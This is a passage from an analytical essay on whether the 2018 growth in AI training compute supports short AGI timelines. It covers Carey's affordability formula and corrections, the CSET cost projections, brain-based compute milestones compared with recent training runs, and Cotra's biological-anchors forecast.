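2. The compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing at about the 2018 rate for several more years.
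3. Nobody knows how much training compute AGI needs, and the amount may lie within the range that this growth would reach.
4. AGI within years therefore deserves some probability, enough to justify preparing for it now.

OpenAI's data directly support only the starting point of premise 2, that the largest training runs had grown at about this rate up to the end of 2017. The prediction that growth would continue relied on separate judgements about chips, parallel training and budgets. Five years of steady growth is some evidence that growth will continue for a sixth year, but much weaker evidence that it will continue for another five.

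The chart cannot establish premise 1, because it doesn't measure capability. AlphaGo Zero plays Go and AlexNet labels photographs, and there is no obvious way to compare how capable they are. Sutskever's test scores fit the premise, and later research strengthened the case for it considerably. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the most general and capable models tend to have used the most training compute, and points to scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the resources used in training. It also notes that performance on an individual task can improve suddenly and unexpectedly, so a forecaster could predict the overall trend correctly and still not know when a particular ability would appear.

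The argument depends most on premise 3, which the compute data do not bear on. It contains two unknowns, the first being how much compute AGI would need and the second whether any amount would be enough without new ideas. On the second, Brockman told VentureBeat in the week of the hearing that OpenAI's systems so far had used simple ideas, and that nobody knew whether those ideas would go further or break down. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic. In The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, he predicted that any group with "a single view of how cognition works" would fail. Comparisons with the brain narrow the first unknown only a little. According to a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and more than 10^21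 was unlikely to be needed, but only "given the right software".

It is still possible to work out how much the trend should matter to someone who accepts this uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods could reach AGI with enough compute. If they can, the forecaster considers the required amount equally likely to fall anywhere in the 20 orders of magnitude above the largest run so far. Five more years of doubling every 3.4 months would cover 5.3 of those 20 orders of magnitude, so the probability of reaching the required amount is

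0.5 × 5.3 / 20 ≈ 13%.

If compute doubled only every 6.8 months, the probability would be about 7%. At the pace of Moore's law it would be about 2%.

The 50% and the 20 orders of magnitude are invented, and other reasonable choices would change the answer several-fold. But comparing the three rates shows why the 2018 finding made short timelines more probable. When compute grows faster, developers test more of the unexplored range in a given time. How much more probable short timelines become depends on assumptions about AGI that can't be derived from the compute trend.

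Ajeya Cotra built a far more detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Cotra estimated the computation transformative AI might need, using the human brain as a guide, and combined this with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper computation and the largest sum anyone would spend on one training run. This replaces premise 2 with separate forecasts of prices and spending, which are easier to check than the extension of a single trend line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which cites Amodei and Hernandez, reports that growth in training compute was still a common starting point for quantitative forecasts of AI.

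### "Cannot be ruled out" and "is likely"

Brockman argued that short timelines could not be ruled out, and told Lipinski plainly that he was not claiming they were likely. A probability of 1% or 30% would fit the first claim, but the second requires more than 50%. Sutskever's "serious possibility" seems to lie between the two.

The weaker claim, "We can't rule it out," was not new. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the estimated chance of human-level AI within nine years was already 10%. The claim was mainly a reply to people who, like Comstock, spoke as if AGI were certain to be decades away. Brockman's written claim that AGI could come sooner than most people expected was more interesting, but to defend it he would have needed to say how likely he thought that was.

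The two claims support very different policies. If it is merely possible that AGI will arrive soon, governments should favour measures that are fairly cheap, take a long time to prepare and are useful even if AGI is far away. Brockman requested such measures at the hearing, asking Congress to invest in measuring AI progress and to lay the foundations for international coordination, starting with contacts between the teams doing the measuring. He suggested that existing agencies could set up standard tests and competitions, and did not want a new agency. Work on safety and misuse, which Amodei and Hernandez wanted to start at once, also fits because it may take years to produce results.

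If AGI were likely within five years, such measures would be far too small. Governments would have to plan for the rapid loss of many jobs, consider binding rules for the largest training runs, negotiate with rival states, and accept serious harm if the forecast proved wrong. Brockman did not propose measures on this scale, and his evidence would not have justified them.

High stakes can make a small probability matter. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Synced quoted in its report on Sutskever's talk, thought that even a 3% chance of malicious AGI was "entirely sufficient to motivate the research". That is a good case for funding some research, but it doesn't establish how much, and taken to an extreme it would justify almost anything. Turchin runs into this problem with the strictest standard he cites, which treats even the smallest risk of global catastrophe as unacceptable. By that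 standard, a 0.003% chance of AGI arriving tomorrow would already be too high. He does not call for emergency action, because a rushed attempt to ban AI would probably fail and could damage slower work on safety.

Measurement was therefore a sensible first request, since it could help Congress learn whether the probability was closer to 1% or 30% before committing to anything expensive. But counting compute could only show whether premise 2 was still true. To learn about premise 3, governments would also have to track what the systems could do and whether the abilities they lacked were appearing as training runs grew.

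## How long the growth could be paid for: the affordability objection

The argument for short timelines assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing at about the 2018 rate for several more years. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than the runs were growing, so the cost of the largest run would have to rise nearly tenfold every year. Even the richest organisations can multiply a budget by ten only a few times. In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey calculated how many more years such growth would be affordable.

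### The formula

Suppose the compute in the largest run grows by g factors of ten a year, and the compute that a dollar buys grows by p factors of ten a year. The cost of the largest run then grows by g − p factors of ten a year:

cost after t years = current cost × 10^((g − p) × t)

Setting this equal to the most that anyone would spend, and solving for t, gives

years left = log10(maximum spend / current spend) ÷ (g − p)

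The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases still possible in the budget, and g − p is the number the trend requires each year. A doubling time of T months corresponds to g = 0.301 × 12/T, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301. For the 3.5-month doubling time first published, g is 1.03.

Because of the logarithm, how long a company can keep up with the trend depends little on the size of its budget. If p is 0.1, ten times the budget lasts only 13 months longer. Cheaper chips don't help much either while p is small compared with g. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the money last about 12% longer. The growth rate matters far more, since halving g makes the same money last more than twice as long.

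### Carey's calculation

Carey took AlphaGo Zero as the largest experiment so far and put its cost at about $10 million. The price data came from AI Impacts, which had found that the amount of computation a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but that tenfold growth had recently been taking 10 to 16 years. Carey used a range of 4 to 12 years for tenfold growth, so p lies between 0.25 and 0.083.

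The calculation uses two spending ceilings. A large technology company might spend $20 billion, roughly the whole annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Starting from $10 million, spending could grow by 3.3 factors of ten before reaching the company ceiling and 4.3 before reaching the government one.

Carey concluded that companies could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. If new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years, or about 10 in total. For the trend to continue much beyond that, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year. Carey thought this was conceivable only if extremely powerful AI was already producing enormous economic gains.

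In the footnotes, Carey mistakenly subtracts p from 0.969 instead of 1.032. With a 3.5-month doubling time, compute takes 0.969 years to grow tenfold, so it grows by 1/0.969, or 1.032, factors of ten a year. With the error corrected, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years rather than every 1.13 to 1.39 years, so the money runs out slightly sooner.

| Ceiling | Carey's footnotes | Corrected |
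|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a large company) | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| $200 billion (1% of US GDP) | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with chips a further 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

The conclusion still holds, because the correction shortens the times in the first two rows by less than six months and the time in the last by less than ten months. The error was this small only because compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the number of years per factor of ten and the number of factors of ten per year were almost equal. With a six-month doubling time they would be 1.66 and 0.60, and the same mistake would have made the results badly wrong.

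In the first two rows, the starting date matters more than the slip. Carey seems to have counted from mid-2018, but the $10 million was the cost of a system that DeepMind published in October 2017. Counting from then makes every date nine months earlier. A company would have reached $20 billion between spring 2021 and the start of 2022, and the government $200 billion between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

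Brockman had forecast to Congress that the growth would continue for five more years. On the corrected figures, that would have raised the cost of a single experiment from $10 million to between $80 billion and $550 billion. Carey called the forecast bold, since by then companies would already have dropped out and the government could continue for at most another year.

### How solid the inputs are

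The starting cost is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Carey cites Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million, though DeepMind also used it for other projects. At Google's public TPU prices, the final run would also have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that, which gives about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million including earlier experiments. Starting from $3 million or $35 million instead of $10 million moves the ceilings by only seven or eight months in either direction.

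The government ceiling rests on an overstated precedent. Carey wrote that the United States had spent 1% of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project, but the source for this figure compared three years of spending with one year's GDP. The project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Apollo programme also peaked at 0.4%. Carey's figure of about 0.5% covered all of NASA, which spent about a third of its budget on other things.

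A ceiling of 0.4% would be $80 billion, which the trend would reach five or six months sooner than $200 billion. That is still an enormous sum for one experiment. The Congressional Research Service puts the whole Apollo programme at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, spread over 14 years. Both programmes were also responses to a threat from a rival country, and each had a single clear goal. A government would probably want a similarly clear idea of what a training run would produce before spending this much.

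Companies might stop increasing their spending on experiments well before it reached their entire research budget. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, said in a December 2019 interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum that top experiments cost seven figures and were getting ten times more expensive each year. Pesenti said they would not reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that". If the largest experiment cost $5 million, a ceiling of $100 million would have ended the trend in about a year and a half. Pesenti underestimated at least what companies would pay for hardware. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster required nearly $10 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, though a cluster can serve many training runs.

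Carey's price range, a tenfold improvement in performance per dollar every 4 to 12 years, has held up best. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. The margin of error, 4.5 to 7.5 years, is entirely within Carey's range. The rate is almost the same over a longer period, as Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Carey's most generous case needed chips to become 1,000 times cheaper on top of the ordinary trend. Nothing close to that has happened, so the 10-year figure was much too optimistic for a 3.5-month doubling time.

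### The projection from CSET

Lohn and Musser (2022), two researchers at CSET, raised the same objection in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, like OpenAI's post. They based their costs on Google's cloud prices. A TPU v3 running at its maximum advertised speed would take about 57 hours to do one petaflop/s-day of work, at a cost of about $450. At that rate, the final run for GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. They deliberately kept this estimate low to avoid overstating the coming slowdown. They thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate, since no chip runs at its maximum speed throughout.

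They then calculated the cost of staying on the 2018 trend line. By the end of 2021, a training run on that line would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The table shows when the projected cost of one run passes some other large expenses, if the price of computation stays constant.

| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
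| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The formula reproduces the last date. $26 trillion is 4.8 factors of ten above $450 million. With a 3.4-month doubling time and constant prices, the cost rises by 1.06 factors of ten a year, so it reaches $26 trillion in 4.5 years. Lohn and Musser calculated that this date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

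Lohn and Musser doubted that prices would fall even that fast. Amazon's cloud prices for GPUs had not changed since at least 2017, and Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more full-precision FLOP per dollar than its predecessor from 2017. Nvidia had made its chips two to three times faster at training mostly by using less precise arithmetic, and they thought this method was reaching its limits. Excess demand was also pushing GPU prices to two or three times retail. Epoch AI's later figures suggest they were too pessimistic about how fast prices would fall, but the error makes little difference to their dates.

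The Apollo row is wrong. Lohn and Musser wrote that the programme had cost 2.2% of GDP in a year, but 2.2% was its share of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service report they cite. The correct share of GDP is 0.4%, which makes the comparison figure about $80 billion. The trend line passes that amount in early 2024.

A more important weakness is that the trend line no longer described real training runs. On the day OpenAI released GPT-3, the line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, more than five times what GPT-3 had used. Lohn and Musser also considered a trillion-parameter model whose developers had published an estimated training time. If it had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the line. If actual runs are a year behind, they reach each ceiling roughly a year later than the line implies. This does not undermine the main conclusion that the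 trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not broken already.

### Limits other than money

Lohn and Musser also asked whether there would be enough chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, training one model on the trend line would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply by a factor of ten, the date would have been only one year later.

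They suspected that the estimate was too high, and it probably was. They assumed that 37% of Nvidia's chips went to data centres because 37% of its revenue came from them, but data-centre chips cost far more than those in home computers. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $28 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 in 2023, at around $30,000 each, or fewer than a million chips.

Manufacturers can make more chips when demand rises, but only so fast. During the surge of 2023, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew 11.5-fold a year, they would take a rapidly increasing share of the world's new chips even at the faster of these rates.

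The other obstacle was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers could not give every chip its own copy. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model released in 2021, needed 280 GPUs to hold a single copy. Its developers divided the layers among 35 servers and split each layer across eight GPUs. Chips that share a model this way must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and with enough chips the connections between them become congested. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

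To compare the limits on growth, Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs a year and cost more than $2 billion. Governments could afford either model, and even the larger one would need only 0.2% of the chips that Lohn and Musser thought data centres received each year. Coordinating the chips therefore looked harder than buying them.

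It is hard to predict when an engineering limit will stop growth, because a new method can remove the limit, as had already happened in 2016. This had happened again by the time of Grok 4, whose training run used about 13 times as much compute as the imaginary GPT-4.

Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to "slow rather than end abruptly", and progress to depend more on better algorithms and on models for particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs. They did not expect algorithms to make up the whole difference, since the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold between 2012 and 2018 while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. They advised the US government to invest in training and attracting researchers rather than simply outspending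 its rivals on compute. *Summary of Scaling AI*, published later by the same centre, CSET, reported that the compute used in the largest models was still growing in the early 2020s, but more slowly.

### How far spare chips and the hardware market could stretch the trend

Amodei and Hernandez had counted on two resources to help sustain the trend: the chips that companies used to run finished models, and the world's $1 trillion hardware market. The formula shows how long each would sustain it.

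Lohn and Musser cite Nvidia's figure that 80 to 90% of AI computation goes to running finished models. If companies moved all the chips used for this to training, they would have five to ten times as many to train with. That would sustain a 3.4-month doubling time for another 8 to 11 months, but it would work only once and leave no chips to serve customers. Companies could gain some more time by concentrating their existing training chips on one run, but this too would work only once.

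OpenAI's post noted that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on hardware, and OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". That is 200,000 times the $5 million worth of hardware at the starting point. At Carey's corrected rates, the trend would close this gap in 5.6 to 6.8 years, and a single training run would then need all the hardware that the world buys in a year.

The post adds that the amortised cost of a run is much lower than the purchase price of the chips, because they last for years and can do other work afterwards. If only a tenth of the hardware cost is charged to a run, the cost of the run reaches any given ceiling a little over a year later, though someone still has to buy the chips first.

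These replies do support Amodei and Hernandez's cautious claim, which was only about the short term. Carey's result is compatible with that claim, since he found that companies could sustain the growth for at least three more years if they were willing to pay. The disagreement was over Brockman's five-year forecast, and Carey had the better argument there.

### A ceiling on the rate, not an end to growth

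The affordability objection is very strong against a 3.4-month doubling time but much weaker against slightly slower growth. The next table starts from Carey's $10 million and assumes that price-performance rises 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured. The middle row uses the growth rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020.

| Doubling time of compute | Growth in cost per year | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion | Growth in compute by then |
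|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 7.7-fold | 3.7 | 4.8 | 140,000-fold |
| 5.2 months | 3.3-fold | 6.3 | 8.2 | 540,000-fold |
| 6 months | 2.7-fold | 7.7 | 10.0 | 1.1 million-fold |

The last column refers to the $200 billion ceiling. If compute grows more slowly, spending reaches the ceiling later but buys more compute, because chips have had longer to get cheaper. A spending limit therefore restricts how fast training compute can grow much more than how large it can eventually get.

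In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time. It found that growth could continue for about 8 years if chips improved slowly, 12 if they improved moderately and 18 if they improved quickly, and it gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%. The 12- and 18-year cases include an extra 3 and 6 years, respectively, for specialised hardware. With those years added, the formula gives nearly the same results from Carey's original starting cost and government ceiling.

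Lennart Heim, who worked on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory pass US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). That is nearly a decade later than Lohn and Musser's date. Heim added that to justify spending even 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

The spending ceiling therefore depends on results. Epoch AI argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because the returns are deeply uncertain and overestimating them would be hugely expensive. If each larger model earns enough to justify the next, the ceiling rises. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that private companies of roughly today's size could fund about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so the increase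 in actual operations would be smaller.

Even after spending reaches its limit, training compute keeps growing as chips improve and the economy expands. With price-performance rising 49% a year and budgets rising 3%, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year and double about every 19 months. Epoch AI made similar assumptions in its projections, in which compute growth returns to roughly the pace of Moore's law. A more recent essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If growth does slow, repeating this decade's increase in the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, would take until about 2050.

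A fast trend therefore concentrates the chance of AGI in the years before the money runs out. For the imaginary forecaster who spread a 50% chance of AGI over 20 orders of magnitude of compute, the probability of having reached AGI rises by about 2.7 percentage points a year while compute doubles every 3.4 months, but by only about 0.5 points a year once growth falls to 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who expected the trend to end soon could still take short timelines seriously, but would have to consider how large training runs could get before then. Carey thought that just 3.5 more years of the trend would make them exceed some estimates of the computation needed to simulate a human brain from birth to adulthood.

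## When the trend would reach the computing power of a human brain

To turn the compute trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster picks an amount of compute that might be enough and works out when the trend line crosses it:

years to the threshold = log10(threshold / largest run so far) ÷ g

As before, g is the number of factors of ten by which training compute grows each year, which is 1.03 for the doubling time Carey used. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, so the trend would reach a threshold a thousand times higher in 3/g = 2.9 years.

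Choosing the threshold is the hard part. The usual guide is the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. Carey derived three thresholds from it, which he called milestones, and admitted that it was controversial which of them might allow AGI.

### Three milestones

The human-childhood milestone is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain in real time, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Over 18 years, or 6,570 days, that median comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, which Carey rounds up to 7 million.

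The estimates behind this median range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The lowest, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, puts the milestone at 200 petaflop/s-days, about a ninth of what AlphaGo Zero had already used. The highest is for a simulation that tracks the metabolome, the small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry, and puts the milestone at 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days.

Carey describes the median as roughly the computing power needed to simulate every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents across a cell's membrane. But the figures he gives, 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million operations per second each, multiply to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not 10^18. Simulating a childhood at that rate would take 0.8 million petaflop/s-days, and the trend would reach that amount 11 months sooner. This error does not affect the median, which comes from AI Impacts.

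Compute alone would not let an AI learn what an 18-year-old has learned. Carey assumed that the AI's learning algorithm would also use computation and data as efficiently as the brain does. The AI would need similar data and built-in knowledge too. These conditions are demanding, especially data efficiency, because AI systems usually need far more practice than people do.

The AlphaGo Zero-games milestone allows for slower learning by assuming that a system of the brain's size needs as much practice to become generally intelligent as AlphaGo Zero needed for Go. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after about 2.5 million games against itself. At an hour a game, that is 285 years of play. Simulating a brain for 285 years instead of 18 takes 16 times as much compute, an increase that would take 14 months on the 2018 trend.

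That could be too little, because general intelligence covers far more than one board game. It could also be too much, because AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. The original AlphaGo trained on 160,000 of them and, by Carey's estimate, needed about a tenth as many games in total as AlphaGo Zero. A simulation may also do ten or more times as much computation as the thinking it reproduces.

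The brain-evolution milestone assumes that human designers contribute almost nothing, so a computer has to find the learning algorithm by re-running natural selection. Carey used Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's figures of 10^25 neurons simulated for a billion years, at 1 to 10^10 operations per neuron per second. These figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could add many orders of magnitude.

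The table shows when the 2018 trend would reach each milestone if cost were no obstacle. The dates assume that compute doubles every 3.5 months, starting from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017.

| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest estimate | 200 | 1.7 × 10^22 | already passed |
| Childhood, median | 6.6 million | 5.7 × 10^26 | spring 2021 |
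| AlphaGo Zero's games, median brain estimate | 104 million | 9.0 × 10^27 | mid-2022 |
| Childhood, highest estimate | 6.6 × 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^33 | start of 2028 |
| Evolution, lowest estimate | 3.7 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^41 | 2035 |
| Evolution, highest estimate | 3.7 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^51 | 2045 |

Under the corrected spending ceilings, a company could barely have paid for the computing in the median estimate for a human childhood. Only a government might have been able to afford a brain's computing over as many games as AlphaGo Zero played. Even Carey's most generous case, with chips a further 1,000 times cheaper, fell slightly short of the highest childhood estimate. He expected the computing needed to match evolution to stay out of reach for many decades.

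Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than re-running evolution, because people would supply most of the algorithm using hardly any computation. He thought AGI could come before or after the AlphaGo Zero-games milestone. As a cruder check, he suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought it was further away should expect AGI to take more than six years, arriving after mid-2024.

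### How close a real run has come

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 81% of Carey's median. Its estimate for Grok 4, released that July, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 88%. Training runs therefore came close to the milestone seven years after Carey wrote. He had calculated that reaching it would take at most 3.5 years if the trend held. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the compute of the largest known run doubled about every eight months on average.

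In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers publish so little about their models that a larger run could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's list has no figure for some leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and where it infers compute from test scores, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, one of them would have passed the median within about a month. Epoch AI also projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Some company has therefore probably passed the median by now. Grok 4's 12% shortfall hardly matters, since the brain estimates range over more than 11 orders of magnitude.

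Language models such as Grok 4 have spent their training compute on a small network with a huge amount of experience, whereas the milestone is based on a child's brain, a large network with very little experience. The two can use the same total compute and learn quite different things. GPT-3 shows the difference most clearly because its figures are public. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that a person would need about 100 billion seconds, or around 100 lifetimes, to read GPT-3's training text. Spreading the model's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP over that time gives 3 × 10^12 operations per second of reading, hundreds of thousands of times less than the median brain estimate.

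Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, the larger run, also did not strike evaluators as markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspected it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

Still, models from the years around the milestone have been very capable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by February 2026, METR had measured models completing tasks that take a person hours and approaching ones that take a day. METR tests models largely on software tasks, and few 18-year-olds could do the longer ones. The models have therefore gone well past the milestone's standard in some kinds of work, but they have not shown that they can learn a new job from as little experience as a teenager can.

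This fits the idea that AI becomes broadly useful at roughly the computing power of a human brain, but it is weak evidence for that particular number. Someone who had believed an estimate 100 times lower could point to the language models of 2022 and 2023 as a similar success.

### A test for threshold arguments

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, set out what an argument from a compute threshold has to establish. His main argument was that fast growth in compute is, if anything, grounds for pessimism about progress. But in a footnote he described how someone could defend the optimistic reading. They would have to:

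- estimate the minimum compute needed to match what the human brain does, using evidence unrelated to how much progress compute currently buys
- predict that this much compute will be available before growth hits its limits
- argue that having it would be nearly sufficient for quickly training systems that can do a large portion of what people can do

Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three parts compelling in one argument.

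Carey's median estimate of the computation a brain does during childhood meets the requirement of being independent of AI progress, since it comes from estimates about the brain. But it also needs to be reasonably precise to be useful, and the range from Moravec's estimate to the one based on simulating the metabolome corresponds to 11 years of growth at the 2018 rate, or more than 16 years at fivefold a year. The milestone also measures the computation needed to simulate a brain, which may be well above the minimum needed to match its abilities.

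In 2018, the trend implied that companies would reach the necessary compute only shortly before they ran out of money. They reached it by increasing compute more slowly, which gave chips time to become cheaper. This part of the argument is therefore stronger than it looked when Garfinkel wrote, but it fails for the evolution milestone and, on any current projection, for the highest childhood estimate.

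The weakest part of the argument was the claim that this much compute would be sufficient. Carey did not really argue for it, and instead assumed an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. *Forecasting transformative AI*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, later explained that compute might not be enough, because developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system an enormous number of attempts at the task it should learn. Karnofsky noted that this last step may be prohibitively difficult for something like scientific research. The models of 2026 make sufficiency more plausible for work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming. But they depended on years of improvements to algorithms as well as on compute, so they do not show that compute alone was nearly enough.

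Garfinkel thought OpenAI's data would play only a modest role even in an argument that passed all three parts. The data might show that the threshold was five years away instead of ten. He concluded that the data alone should not substantially raise anyone's probability of near-term AGI, and should only bring forward the expected date for people who already thought it likely.

The growth rate of compute can matter a great deal to timelines, but only for someone who already has other reasons to think a certain threshold might be enough for AGI. Suppose someone gives that a 30% chance, then learns that compute will reach the threshold in five years instead of ten. Their probability of AGI within seven years rises from almost nothing to about 30%.

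### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, written at Open Philanthropy, makes each of these steps explicit. The report came out of her discussions with two technical advisers, one of them Dario Amodei, though she stresses that the conclusions are her own. Cotra asked when developers might be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

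Cotra weighted six hypotheses, or anchors, for how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. The table shows her weights. The medians for the genome and neural network anchors are from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | a brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
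| Genome | a brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | the same network, examples of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | the same network, examples of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | – | 10% |

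The lifetime anchor is close to Carey's childhood milestone. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, and a billion seconds at that speed comes to 10^24 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM had used 2.5 times as much by 2022. Cotra raised her figure about a thousandfold, to 10^27. That is less than twice Carey's median, even though her estimate of the brain's speed is a thousand times lower than his.

She had several reasons for the adjustment. AI systems needed much more experience than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had trained for 10,000 human lifetimes, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system had trained for 200. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. And things people build tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

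Even after this adjustment, Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. If it were right, training a transformative model would probably have cost between $30 million and $1 billion, and she thought some well-funded company would already have done it. Her argument assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity, which is doubtful because nobody had tried the method on such a scale. Companies did spend similar sums once they had seen what smaller models could do.

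Most of the weight is on the neural network anchors, which calculate training compute as

compute per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra assumed that each subjective second would take about 10^16 operations, ten times her figure for the brain, and that the network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The number of training examples grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The length of an example, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word but could be months for learning a new profession, in which case every example would take millions of times as much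 computation. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that METR's measurements already rule out the shortest horizon, because models can do tasks lasting hours and AGI has not arrived. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can complete with the length of the examples it needs in training. Nobody has yet trained a network as large as the short-horizon anchor describes. If anything, models that spent much of their training predicting the next word can now do tasks lasting hours, which is evidence that very long examples may be unnecessary.

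Cotra's evolution anchor assumes 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, over 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP. It is a near upper bound, because she gave a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than the world's animals used in one second of evolution, so if machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny early jellyfish.

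Cotra forecast that the compute developers could afford would grow more slowly than the 2018 trend. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, while the price of computation halved about every 2.5 years. Together, these rates would double the compute in the largest run every 13 months after 2025. Better algorithms would also halve the compute required every two to three years. Combined with the anchors, these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median.

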